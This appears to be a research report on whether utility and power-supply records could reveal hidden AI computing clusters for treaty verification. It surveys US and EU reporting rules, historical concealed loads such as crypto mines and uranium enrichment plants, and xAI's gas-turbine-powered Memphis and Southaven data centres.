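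PJM has its own register, the Large Load Registry, which was due to start on 12 October. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* describes it as a database to which utilities must report customers who use large amounts of power at one site. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts the threshold at 50 megawatts. The registry matters for collusion because PJM, as well as the utility, would expect to be told about the load. A utility that wanted to protect a customer would have to leave it out of the registry, and PJM might then ask where 150 megawatts were going.

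The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the technical rules for the high-voltage grid. In July, FERC directed it to prepare mandatory standards for data centres and similar customers (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). The draft applies to "computational loads" of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or higher (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, so the standards are not yet binding.

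The term "computational load" is useful to an inspector because somebody has to decide which customers it covers. That would give a utility a reason to ask about a customer's business, which it could previously ignore. But the term also covers cryptocurrency mines, so it would not expose an AI cluster that posed as one.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) plans to survey data centres directly. In April its administrator told Senator Elizabeth Warren that voluntary trial surveys would come before a mandatory national one. According to EIA (2026), the trials included questions on annual electricity use, types of data centre, servers and behind-the-meter generation. Warren's office had also asked for hourly and peak consumption. The difference matters to an inspector because an annual total does not show when the load ran or how it varied.

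The national survey is now a formal proposal. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the form would go to every American data centre with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The EIA estimates that there would be 1,400 respondents, but the notice does not specify whether they would have to reply. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, and a confidentiality law would restrict individual answers to statistical work. Unless that law changed, treaty inspectors could not use the survey as a list of sites to visit.

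Utilities may have to start reporting computing sites to the EIA. 商傳媒 reports that on 1 December Congress passed a bill requiring the agency to add these sites to Form 861, the annual return that utilities file about their sales. Utilities would then need a way to tell which of their customers run computers. Another bill was still in committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) says it would make operators of AI facilities above 50 megawatts report their environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The bill defines an AI facility by whether it houses equipment for training or running AI, which is much closer to what a treaty inspector wants to know than whether a customer runs computers.

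The European Union has a lower threshold. Its energy efficiency directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as total energy use, water use and renewable energy. Tanner and colleagues think these figures could help show how AI affects electricity demand, but the common standards for measuring a data centre's energy use do not separate AI from other computing. The directive also exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, which a government might use to hide a cluster. A rating scheme that the European Commission proposed in 2026 has the same threshold but would not make sites reveal their total power use, according to Engadget's *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water*.

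The table converts each threshold into a number of H100s, at 1.3 kilowatts per chip where the threshold covers computing equipment and 1.56 kilowatts where it covers the whole site, including cooling.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Threshold | Roughly equal to | Who receives the information | Off-grid sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas S.B. 6 | Law | 75 MW | 48,000 H100s | Utility, ERCOT, state commission | Not covered |
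| FERC large-load orders | Proceedings under way | 50 MW, above 69 kV | 32,000 H100s | Grid operator, on terms still open | Not covered |
| PJM registry | Approved, due to start in October | 50 MW | 32,000 H100s | PJM | Not covered |
| NERC standards | Awaiting FERC's decision | 50 MW, at least 100 kV | 32,000 H100s | Depends on the final standards | Not covered |
| EIA survey | Proposed | 1 MW of computing equipment | 770 H100s | EIA | Apparently covered |
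| EU energy reporting | Law | 500 kW of computing equipment | 380 H100s | EU database | Covered, except defence |

The thresholds in the American grid rules are too high to cover the smallest clusters that verification researchers hope to detect by their power use. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 16 megawatts with cooling, well below the 50-megawatt threshold. Its utility would still have to connect it and would know about the load, but these rules would not require the utility to tell anyone. With chips three years newer than the H100, a site just under 50 megawatts could have the computing power of about 130,000 H100s.

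### Sites with their own generators

The grid rules are also weak where a site makes its own power. Texas applies its standards to customers who request a connection, so they don't cover an off-grid site. It is less clear whether they would cover a site that used 150 megawatts but requested only 50 from the utility. One clause of the Act would exclude the site based on the size of the requested connection, but another would include it based on the total load at the site. The state's detailed rules would have to settle whether the standards apply.

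A data centre that takes its power directly from an existing power station gets more scrutiny. In Texas, the station's owner must notify ERCOT before supplying a new large load this way. ERCOT then has 120 days to study the effect on the grid, and the state commission has 60 days to approve the arrangement, refuse it or set conditions. The commission must post its decision online, without the confidential details. These rules make it harder to hide a cluster at a commercial power station, but the Act exempts some cases, including a station whose majority owner at the start of 2025 was the data centre's parent company. FERC handles these sites separately and excludes them from its proposed definition of a large load.

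The EIA and EU surveys collect information about data centres themselves, so they can cover one that no utility serves. But both depend on the operator to report the data centre or on an official who already knows where it is. An owner who is breaking an international agreement would readily ignore a statistical survey. This weakness will matter more as private generation spreads. In March 2026, seven technology companies promised the US government that they would "build, bring, or buy" the power they need.

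### Whether the utility has to know

By the time a utility has connected 150 megawatts for a customer, it will usually know that the customer runs a data centre or something like one. The new rules on computational loads should make that more certain.

The utility can still know very little about what the data centre does. An honest engineer could approve the connection, visit the substation every month and believe that the building hosts company websites. The owner therefore does not need the utility to knowingly take part, and it would be a mistake to ask.

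An inspector could still find a hidden cluster by comparing the utility's records with the treaty's register of clusters. The records contain the site's address, its peak demand, the legal customer and perhaps a written statement about the site's business. Any false statement in them would help show that the owner meant to deceive. A treaty could also require utilities to check the register before they connect a data centre. The owner would then have to lie about the building's use or find an accomplice at the utility.

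## How power suppliers exposed or helped conceal other large loads

No treaty limits computing yet, so there are no cases of a hidden cluster violating one. But people have hidden other things that use a lot of electricity, including cryptocurrency mines, indoor cannabis farms and uranium enrichment plants. Their power suppliers sometimes told the authorities, sometimes took no interest, and sometimes helped hide them.

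### A cryptocurrency mine in Fuzhou

The case closest in size to a large AI cluster involved a cryptocurrency mining company in Fuzhou, a city in China's inland Jiangxi province. *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary* (Yang, 2023) reports the official version of events. The company ran about 160,000 machines and used around 10% of Fuzhou's electricity from 2017 to 2020. Xiao Yi, the local Communist Party secretary and the most powerful man in the city, promoted it as a "big data" and "cloud computing" business. In 2018 Beijing asked local governments to help miners leave the business. Xiao instead told city departments to make up statistics and change the category of the company's electricity use.

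Yang gives no figure in megawatts, but the equipment allows a rough estimate. The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) reports that Genesis Mining, a foreign partner, sued for the return of 560,000 graphics processors and 60,580 Antminer S9s, a common bitcoin machine. An S9 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so the S9s would need 79 megawatts. At 100 to 150 watts each, the graphics processors would add 56 to 84 megawatts. If everything ran at once, the total would be around 150 megawatts, about what 100,000 H100s and their cooling would draw.

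The city government publicly announced a site of 3.2 million square feet for half a million "super servers" but did not say what the servers would do. Employees told a Chinese newspaper that on some days seven or eight groups of guests came to learn from the company. *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* (Shen, 2023) reports that Xiao told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect. The cover story worked partly because a mine closely resembles a cloud-computing centre.

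Many people could have known about the mining. The company's controller, Lin Qingxing, later said that he had told Xiao about it. The company had more than 1,000 staff, and somebody in the city departments had to change the figures. It is unclear whether the local grid company knew what the machines did, although it must have noticed a customer using a tenth of the city's power. *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023) reports that the court that sentenced Xiao to life in prison in 2023 found that he had given miners "electricity-related support", which could mean cheap power, a quick connection or false records.

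A dispute between business partners seems to have exposed the mine. In September 2018 Lin's company stopped paying Genesis its share of the coins, saying Genesis had not paid its power bills, according to The Block's *China Supreme Court sides with Genesis Mining*. Genesis sued in May 2019. People familiar with the case told The Block that the local government protected Lin at first, so Genesis took the matter to the German embassy, and it eventually reached China's Supreme Court. By then senior officials were looking into activity in Lin's data centres. The party's investigators opened their case against Xiao in May 2021, the same month Beijing began a national crackdown on mining, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause. Xiao became the first official the party's watchdog expelled over alleged corruption linked to mining, according to Wang's *China accuses digital economy promoter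 of crypto-linked corruption*.

Xiao's order to reclassify the electricity suggests that he thought accurate records would reveal the mine. It also shows that a government can tamper with power data most easily in the statistics officials compile after the utility reads the meters. Foreign inspectors would therefore want the meter readings themselves.

Power stations can supply false figures too. During an economic slowdown in 2012, Chinese officials forced power-plant managers not to report to Beijing how far electricity demand had fallen, according to power executives interviewed for a Taipei Times story (2012). Meanwhile, unburned coal was piling up at the country's biggest storage areas. The officials were hiding a drop in demand rather than an extra load, but the case still weakens the precedent that Wasil and colleagues draw from economists who checked China's growth figures against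 its energy use. It also shows that people in the power industry both helped hide the drop and told reporters about it within the same few months.

### Miners who bought from willing suppliers

In the south-western province of Yunnan, the suppliers themselves broke the rules. Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining* reports that the province's energy authority announced during the crackdown that it had ended illegal supply to bitcoin miners from small and midsize hydropower stations. In the rainy season, such stations can often generate more power than the grid will buy, and miners will take the surplus at any hour. The owner of a small dam could hardly fail to know that a customer was running mining machines. This is the clearest example here of suppliers helping for money, and they might be as willing to sell surplus power to an AI company.

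Four years earlier, a state-owned power company in neighbouring Sichuan had circulated an "emergency notice" that called bitcoin mining illegal and told generators to stop supplying it or face punishment. An executive then said the notice was misworded, according to Caixin Global's *Electric Company in Sichuan Denies Ban on Bitcoin Mining* (2017). The company evidently knew, or strongly suspected, that generators in the province were selling power to miners.

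Other miners ran their machines on the electricity accounts of public institutions. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) reports that the crackdown uncovered hundreds of them. The utility's customer in such a case is a real and respectable organisation, and a few extra kilowatts are hard to notice on its bill. In Jiangsu, the telecommunications regulator traced miners by their internet addresses, which works because a mining machine keeps exchanging messages with other miners. The method would be much less useful against AI training, whose distinctive traffic Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay inside the building.

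The U.S. government struggled to find cryptocurrency mines even though American miners had no ban to evade. For *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the EIA built its list of 137 mines from trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to members of Congress, not from utility records. The agency says mines are hard to pick out among millions of electricity customers because they vary so widely in size, and hard to track because miners move to wherever power is cheap.

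The resulting list had large gaps. The agency could estimate maximum demand at only 101 of the sites, and the 10,275 megawatts come entirely from those. They therefore average about 102 megawatts, enough for 65,000 H100s with cooling, rather than 75. Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) notes that the agency had both location and capacity for just 52. The agency's estimate of the electricity that American bitcoin mining used in 2023 ranged from 25 to 91 terawatt-hours.

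Each of those 100-megawatt sites had a supplier that knew exactly where it was, but nobody had required the suppliers to report that information to the federal government. When the agency tried to collect it from the miners with a compulsory emergency survey in 2024, an industry group and the mining company Riot sued, and the agency dropped the survey within weeks.

Power-plant returns did show the effect of cryptocurrency miners at five small stations in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. Nearly every American power plant reports to EIA how much electricity it generates and how much it uses on site. At these five, output and the share used on site both rose sharply from 2021 because miners had moved in. An analyst could in principle search for the same pattern to find a data centre inside a power station, the arrangement that worries Wasil and colleagues. EIA, however, first learned from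 press articles and company reports that miners were at the plants, and then looked at the data.

### Cannabis and the electricity bill

Police have used electricity records against indoor cannabis growers for decades, because the lamps and fans use far more power than an ordinary household. In Calgary in 2004, officers noticed a house with damp windows and no snow on its roof. At their request, the utility, Enmax, fitted a device that recorded the current flowing into the house for five days. The readings rose and fell in a regular cycle of about 18 hours, which matched the way growers run their lamps. Police used the readings to get a search warrant and found the plants.

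The owner, Daniel Gomboc, argued that police should have had a warrant before the utility measured anything. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *R. v. Gomboc* (2010). The result was closer than it looks because three of the seven relied mainly on an Alberta regulation that let utilities share customer information with police unless the customer had objected, and Gomboc had not objected.

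Enmax is a good example of a utility that willingly gave police evidence, though police already had an address. A monthly bill would have shown only that the house used a lot of power, or not even that, since growers often wire around the meter. The detailed recording showed when the house used power, much as a fast recorder at a substation might pick up the pattern of power use during AI training.

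A California utility came closer to the power monitoring that treaty researchers propose. For about ten years, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District searched customer records by postcode at the request of police and passed on the addresses of heavy users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group involved in a lawsuit over the practice, counts more than 33,000 such tips. In November 2025 a state court ruled the programme illegal. California law lets a utility hand over records for an ongoing investigation, but the judge found that searching whole postcodes in the hope of finding a crime did not qualify.

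In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city utility conducts a search under the Constitution when it records a home's electricity consumption every 15 minutes. The court allowed the practice because the city wanted the data to run its network, but warned that it might rule differently if police had easier access to the data.

These rulings concern homes, and a company with a 100-megawatt substation could not expect the same privacy. Still, they suggest that a utility's willingness to help is not enough. A country that joined an AI agreement would probably have to pass a law allowing officials to search customer records in bulk. Without one, a court might throw out the first case.

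### Uranium enrichment and its power supply

Governments have much more experience than miners or cannabis growers at hiding large loads, and their best-documented attempts involve uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, typically to about 90% for a bomb. The first industrial-scale enrichment plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee during the Second World War, used enormous amounts of electricity. One separated the isotopes with giant electromagnets. Another, K-25, used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers that the lighter isotope passes slightly more easily.

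Oak Ridge drew about 300 megawatts at its peak in 1945, or roughly 1% of the electricity generated in the United States. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, supplied much of it. The army also built its own 238-megawatt coal-fired power station beside K-25, as Vincent Jones describes in the army's official history, *Manhattan* (1985). The Authority still knew about the site, but the army did not need to hide it from the utility because both belonged to the same government, the country was at war, and few outsiders learned that the project involved uranium.

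The utility that supplied Oak Ridge knew about the load throughout and did not reveal it. Germany and Japan apparently never worked out the site's purpose from its electricity use. The Soviet Union learned the purpose through spies, among them Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the theory of diffusion, and George Koval, a soldier posted to the site. President Truman made it public in August 1945.

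After the war, American analysts tried to estimate Soviet bomb production from the power supplied to Soviet diffusion plants. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and a diffusion plant needs about 2,400 kilowatt-hours for each. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 200 units. A plant that drew 500 megawatts all year would use 4.4 terawatt-hours, enough for about 1.8 million units, or nine tonnes of weapons-grade uranium. If the Soviet equipment needed 3,000 kilowatt-hours per unit, the same electricity would yield about seven tonnes. The analysts had to guess how efficient the machines were. An inspector using the same method to estimate a data centre's computation from its energy use would have to guess which chips it held.

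CIA analysts needed to know how much power the secret Soviet atomic plants received, and Soviet utilities would not tell them. *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), an article by the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt in the agency's internal journal, later declassified, describes how a power supplier accidentally helped them estimate it. In 1958 the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* printed a photograph of the control room in Sverdlovsk that ran the Urals electricity network. Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves used the display on the control room wall, along with details gathered over years from newspapers and travellers, to reconstruct the network and estimate how much power went to the atomic sites.

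This source of evidence became much weaker when centrifuges replaced diffusion. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards. A modern one needs about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, and a bomb's worth of uranium takes around 5,000 units. Producing that much in a year would require an average of 1.4 megawatts by diffusion but 29 kilowatts by centrifuge, about what two dozen American homes use. A real plant would need more for ventilation and cooling, but still too little to stand out to a utility.

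The Soviet Union began using centrifuges on an industrial scale in the early 1960s and kept this secret until the late 1980s. Iran later built a centrifuge plant under a mountain at Fordow. The American, British and French leaders revealed the plant in 2009 and credited intelligence work. Electricity plays little part in the public accounts of its discovery.

AI hardware is improving more gradually than enrichment did. If computing per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, chips will take about eight years to match the centrifuge's nearly fiftyfold gain. If training methods also keep improving at their recent pace, the electricity needed to train an AI to a given ability could fall that far in about two and a half years. An agreement that halted chip production and research might prevent most of this. Without one, electricity use could become a much weaker clue to AI, as it did for enrichment,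 within the life of a single treaty.

### Utility staff as witnesses and accomplices

No utility in these cases reported a paying customer on its own initiative. Enmax helped after police gave it an address, and the Sacramento utility searched its records because police asked. Theft is the usual exception, since a utility that loses money to a bypassed meter has its own reason to look for the culprit. The owner of a hidden AI cluster could avoid giving the utility that reason by paying its bills on time.

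The accomplices had different motives. Yunnan's dam owners presumably wanted the money, while the Fuzhou departments and the plant managers of 2012 were obeying officials who could end their careers. People who keep a secret under orders have little loyalty to it, and some will talk when they can do so safely, as the power executives did in 2012. An inspector would do better to approach them away from their superiors, and ideally out of reach of the local government.

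The Fuzhou case somewhat qualifies Baker and colleagues' point about accomplices. Over 1,000 employees, several city departments and a stream of visitors could have informed on the mine, but it still ran for about three years. Getting past the local protection took a partner that had lost a fortune and could appeal to a foreign embassy. Utility employees who discover a hidden cluster will rarely have that motive or outside help. They may need a reporting channel that gets past local protection, as the embassy did for Genesis.

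### Loads that nobody found

These examples are seriously biased toward failed concealment, because a hidden load that nobody discovers leaves no court record or news story. They therefore make concealment look harder than it is. Oak Ridge and the Soviet centrifuges are partial exceptions, because their owners eventually revealed them. In both cases the supplier kept quiet, or never knew, for as long as its government wanted. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are a reason not to be much reassured by the miners who got caught.

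The cases also differ greatly in scale. The table converts each load into the number of H100s it could run, with cooling included.

| Case | Approximate load | H100s it could run | Supplier's part | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzhou mine | 150 MW | 96,000 | Unclear; city officials helped | Probably a partner's lawsuit |
| Calgary cannabis house | Tens of kilowatts at most | A few dozen at most | Helped police | Signs outside, then a recorder |
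| Oak Ridge, 1945 | 300 MW | 190,000 | Supplied it and kept quiet | Spies, then the president |
| Soviet diffusion plant | Hundreds of megawatts | 100,000 or more | Kept quiet, apart from a photograph | Analysis of the grid |
| Small centrifuge plant | 30 kW | 20 | Little to notice | Usually other intelligence |

The cannabis cases are evidence about how utilities and police cooperate, but a house's electrical load is thousands of times smaller than that of a cluster that would worry a treaty inspector. Cryptocurrency mines are about the right size and contain similar equipment, but a miner can tolerate frequent shutdowns and move the machines to another province in containers. A training cluster needs fast links between its chips and would lose a good deal by moving, so its owner would have to deal with the same supplier for longer.

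Bitcoin mining also provides rare evidence of how much a search can miss. China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021 and closed mines across the country, yet it still accounted for 21% of bitcoin mining that December, according to a Cambridge University estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. The worldwide network used very roughly 100 terawatt-hours a year at the time, so the miners who remained in China, where the state owns most of the grid, would have been drawing more than 2 gigawatts. That is enough to power over a million H100s. The estimate relies on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, and the load was probably spread over many small sites. Some local officials may also have known and done nothing.

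Outsiders could detect so much surviving mining only because anyone can calculate the bitcoin network's total computing power. There is no such total for AI clusters, and the nearest substitute is to compare the number of chips manufactured with the number traced.

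## What happened at xAI's sites in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened two large data centres in Memphis in under two years, and for long stretches it powered both mainly with gas turbines. Colossus 1 started in 2024 with a very small grid connection and got a large one the following spring. Colossus 2 ran without significant utility power until late 2026, on electricity from a plant about a mile away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026, so recent reports call the owner SpaceX or SpaceXAI.

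The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the first site in June 2024, and Musk has promoted both sites on social media. Lawsuits, permit files and utility statements show who outside the company knew about the power supply and when they found out.

### Colossus 1 and its grid connection

Musk was told that a new data centre could take two years to build, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. xAI looked for an empty factory instead and found a former Electrolux plant in a Memphis industrial park. The grid initially supplied the site with only 8 megawatts (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*), enough to run about 5,000 H100s with their cooling, but xAI wanted to run 100,000 chips.

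Mobile gas generators made up the shortfall in grid power. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview, dates the first generator deliveries to June 2024 and the first computing to September. If the grid supply stayed at 8 megawatts that winter and all 100,000 chips ran at full power, the generators would have produced about 95% of the site's electricity.

xAI was also applying for a proper connection. In Memphis the federal Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) generates the electricity, and a city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), delivers it. MLGW counts any request of 5 megawatts or more as a large load, a much lower threshold than the 75 megawatts in Texas. The customer pays for the load study.

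TVA's board approved 150 megawatts for xAI in November 2024. Its chief executive, Jeff Lyash, told reporters that TVA could not turn down a request from one of its local power companies. "We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes," he said, according to Louisville Public Media, though TVA could decide when and on what terms. TVA required xAI to be able to cut its demand within 30 minutes of a request, and xAI agreed to install large batteries to help it do so.

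The obligation to serve limits what a utility can do if it only vaguely suspects a customer of hiding an AI cluster. The utility could impose conditions and ask for studies, but it would probably need a legal reason to refuse service outright, and a treaty would have to provide one.

On 1 May 2025 the site began taking 150 megawatts from the grid, 142 of them through a new substation that xAI had paid for. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) also reported that 150 megawatts of batteries were in place and that about half of the turbines would be removed within two months. The others would power a second batch of chips until another substation opened in the autumn, and then serve as backup.

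That substation seems to have been a little late. It looked finished and connected to the building by February 2026 in satellite images that Epoch AI studied. Cleanview counted 12 turbines still on site in May, with a capacity of about 198 megawatts, and estimated that the grid could supply 300 megawatts. The site had depended almost entirely on its own generators, but now got most of its capacity from the utility.

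### Whether the utility supplied the turbines' gas

By the spring of 2025 the turbines were unpopular, and MLGW wanted to distance itself from them. "MLGW has no role in xAI's use of turbines," MLGW (2025) said in a statement on 5 May. It added that it had no authority over xAI's use of turbines or any other power source behind the meter.

The same statement says the site "is connected to and uses natural gas" from a 16-inch main that was there before xAI arrived. It also says xAI paid for an 8-inch tap to increase the flow and buys the gas at the ordinary commercial rate.

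MLGW does not say what burned this gas, but it is hard to see what else could have besides the turbines. Chips run on electricity, and a data centre needs cooling rather than heating. Small turbines turn roughly a third of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so making 148 megawatts around the clock would take something like 35 million cubic feet of gas a day, about as much as 200,000 American homes use. MLGW therefore almost certainly delivered the turbines' fuel, even though it neither owned nor regulated the turbines.

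The two halves of the statement are compatible if "no role" means no say in the decision. But the gas account would have been nearly as useful to an investigator as an electricity account. When xAI generated its own power, most of the evidence moved from MLGW's electricity meter to its gas meter. In a city where separate companies sell gas and electricity, the evidence would have moved to a different company.

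### Counting turbines from the air

The Shelby County Health Department issues air permits in Memphis. xAI ran its first turbines without one under a 364-day exemption, as The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* explains. In early 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines.

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a group of environmental lawyers, arranged two flights over the site and found 35 turbines. xAI's permit application covered only the 15 it meant to keep and did not claim that the site had no others. An official who relied on the application would have missed more than half of the turbines there.

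After campaigners threatened to sue, the department approved the 15 turbines. xAI then removed the other 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. An SELC lawyer told Scientific American that the temporary turbines disappeared from Memphis at about the time similar ones began appearing in Mississippi.

Ordinary photographs show how many turbines a site has but often not how many are running. Campaigners used thermal cameras to find out how many were running. These cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, and a running turbine's exhaust stack shows up as a bright spot because it is far hotter than anything near it.

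The best-documented thermal survey comes from Southaven. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, included it in a lawsuit against xAI in April 2026. The images came from a flight on 31 October 2025 by SouthWings, a charity whose volunteer pilots fly for conservation groups. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) reports that the ordinary photographs showed 18 turbines and the thermal image showed at least nine of them running. The plaintiffs could tell the turbine models apart because five of the hot stacks were round and four were rectangular.

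Here the thermal count was lower than the number xAI acknowledged. Five days after the flight, xAI's consultants described the fleet to the state regulator as operating, and the NAACP took this to mean all 18 turbines. The thermal count and the NAACP's reading could both be right, because the data centre may have needed only half the turbines that day, or some may have been down for maintenance. A thermal image shows only the minimum number of turbines running at one moment, so an inspector would need many flights to learn a plant's usual output.

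Journalists later used a drone in the same way. In *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, Earthjustice, another group of lawyers in the case, credits the news organisation Floodlight with thermal footage of turbines running in early 2026. By then, federal officials held that such turbines needed permits.

### A power plant in Mississippi for a data centre in Tennessee

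For its second data centre, xAI took over a large building on Tulane Road in Memphis, very near the Mississippi border. The utility MLGW said in May 2025 that xAI had first asked for 260 megawatts and had since discussed up to 1,100, but had not submitted a final request. It also said the building was using no significant electricity or gas.

In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former power station in Southaven. MZX Tech is registered in Wyoming and has its main office in Texas. Most people would not recognize its name, but the state knew xAI was the owner because xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) on 25 July about the company's plans to generate power there.

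MDEQ answered in four days with a two-paragraph letter exempting the turbines from air permits. The agency classed them as "mobile" because each sat on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would stay less than 12 months. Three turbines were on site by 1 August, a week after Mayo's email.

The consultants then emailed MDEQ regular updates, which the NAACP obtained and attached to its complaint. In mid-August they expected the fleet to reach 16 turbines. By 6 September the plan was for 17, and on 10 September they added an eighteenth. On 11 December they said that nine more would arrive within a week. The emails show how quickly such a plant can grow, though they leave some dates uncertain. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) puts all 18 on site by the end of August, but by the consultants' account the last had not yet arrived.

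Some local officials knew about the project before their voters did. Scientific American reports that William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, signed a non-disclosure agreement a few days before the company revealed the project. The secrecy was brief and covered the announcement rather than the existence of the plant, which people living nearby would soon have noticed.

### Why the turbine counts differ

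Published counts of xAI's generators in Southaven range from 18 to 69, mostly because xAI kept adding more between counts. Some sources also counted different things.

| Date | Turbines | Capacity | Who counted | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | 18 | 400.5 MW | xAI's consultants | Temporary turbines on site or on their way |
| 18 December 2025 | 27 | At least 495 MW | xAI's consultants and the NAACP | Temporary turbines |
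| March 2026 | 41 | About 1,200 MW | MDEQ | Permanent turbines with a permit, not yet installed |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | Not given | NAACP, from overhead images | Temporary turbines |
| May 2026 | 46 | Not given | MDEQ | Temporary turbines |
| 13 May 2026 | 59 | About 1,300 MW | Cleanview, from a satellite image | All turbines visible |
| June 2026 | 60 | Not given | MDEQ | Temporary turbines |
| July 2026 | 69 | 1,775 MW | MDEQ | Temporary turbines |

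The 41 turbines are a separate plant that xAI is building to replace the temporary machines, so it would be a mistake to add them to the 27 or treat them as permission for the 27. Confusingly, Scientific American reports that at least 27 of the permanent turbines were under construction in July. Numbers from the two cities also get mixed up. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) describes a letter in which a congressman contrasted 60 turbines with 15 permit applications, but the 60 were in Southaven and the 15 were almost certainly those at Colossus 1 in Memphis.

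The state's count of 46 and Cleanview's count of 59 are the hardest to reconcile, since both date from May. The state's total rose from 46 to 60 within about a month, so counts taken in early May and mid-May could differ a lot. Cleanview may also have included machines that had arrived but MDEQ had not yet recorded. Its count is close to the official June count, which suggests both were roughly right.

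The turbines' total capacity depends on their ratings as well as their number. The complaint's figure of 495 megawatts is based on 13 megawatts for each of the 14 smallest turbines and 22 to 25 for each of the rest. The consultants' total of 400.5 megawatts for the first 18 turbines is possible only with higher ratings of 16.5 megawatts for each small turbine, 25 for most of the others and 35 for one. At those ratings, the 27 turbines could generate about 566 megawatts, so the NAACP was right to say "at least" 495.

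xAI's later turbines were larger. MDEQ's figures imply that the company added 42 turbines, totaling about 1,280 megawatts, between January and July 2026. They averaged about 30 megawatts each, compared with 18 for the first 27. An estimate of the plant's output based on the total number of turbines and the old average would have been nearly a third too low.

The public's information also lagged behind the state's. xAI said in January that it was running 27 turbines, and the NAACP sued over 33 in early May, but MDEQ's total for that month was 46. The plaintiffs had lawyers, public records and regular overhead images of a plant at a publicly known address, but they still missed perhaps a dozen turbines because their latest images were a few weeks old.

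### The grid arrives at Colossus 2

Cleanview found in May 2026 that Colossus 2 had no utility power. Its turbines supplied the data centre over the company's own lines. This is the clearest evidence from either site that on-site generation can replace the utility as the main supplier, even on a very large scale. At 1.56 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 1,775 megawatts could run more than a million H100s.

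MLGW nonetheless knew that the building existed, that xAI owned it and that it might eventually need up to 1,100 megawatts. xAI had volunteered the number because it wanted grid power as soon as possible. The owner of a hidden cluster who meant to stay off the grid would have no reason to tell the utility how much power the cluster might need.

The company kept asking for power, and in August 2026 it requested a direct supply from TVA, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. At the end of November, TVA announced that it had connected Colossus 2. Skidmore (2026) reports in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that Musk said the connection would bring almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm the figure or say how much power was immediately available. The gas plant is supposed to remain the main source while the grid's share grows over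 time, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网*.

Colossus 2 was therefore off the grid for only about a year. xAI used turbines to avoid waiting for the utility, and at both sites it took grid power when it became available. xAI's experience is weak evidence about how an owner would manage if it had to stay off the grid for as long as a treaty lasted.

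### The lawsuit over the permits

American law requires the owner of a large new source of air pollution to get a permit before construction. The owner must estimate the emissions, install good pollution controls and give the public a chance to comment. xAI had no such permit for the temporary turbines and relied on MDEQ's letter instead.

The NAACP warned the company in February 2026 that it intended to sue, and filed its complaint on 14 April. It makes two main arguments against the exemption. The first is that a turbine on a trailer is not a mobile source in the way a truck is, because it stays in place while it runs. The second is that Mississippi's rules list fifteen kinds of equipment that need no permit, and temporary equipment is not one of them.

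The plaintiffs estimate that 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, and that 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 tons. Nobody in the case has yet proved how much the turbines actually emitted. xAI projects that the permanent plant will emit about 425 tons a year, although it can generate more than twice as much power as the first 27 turbines.

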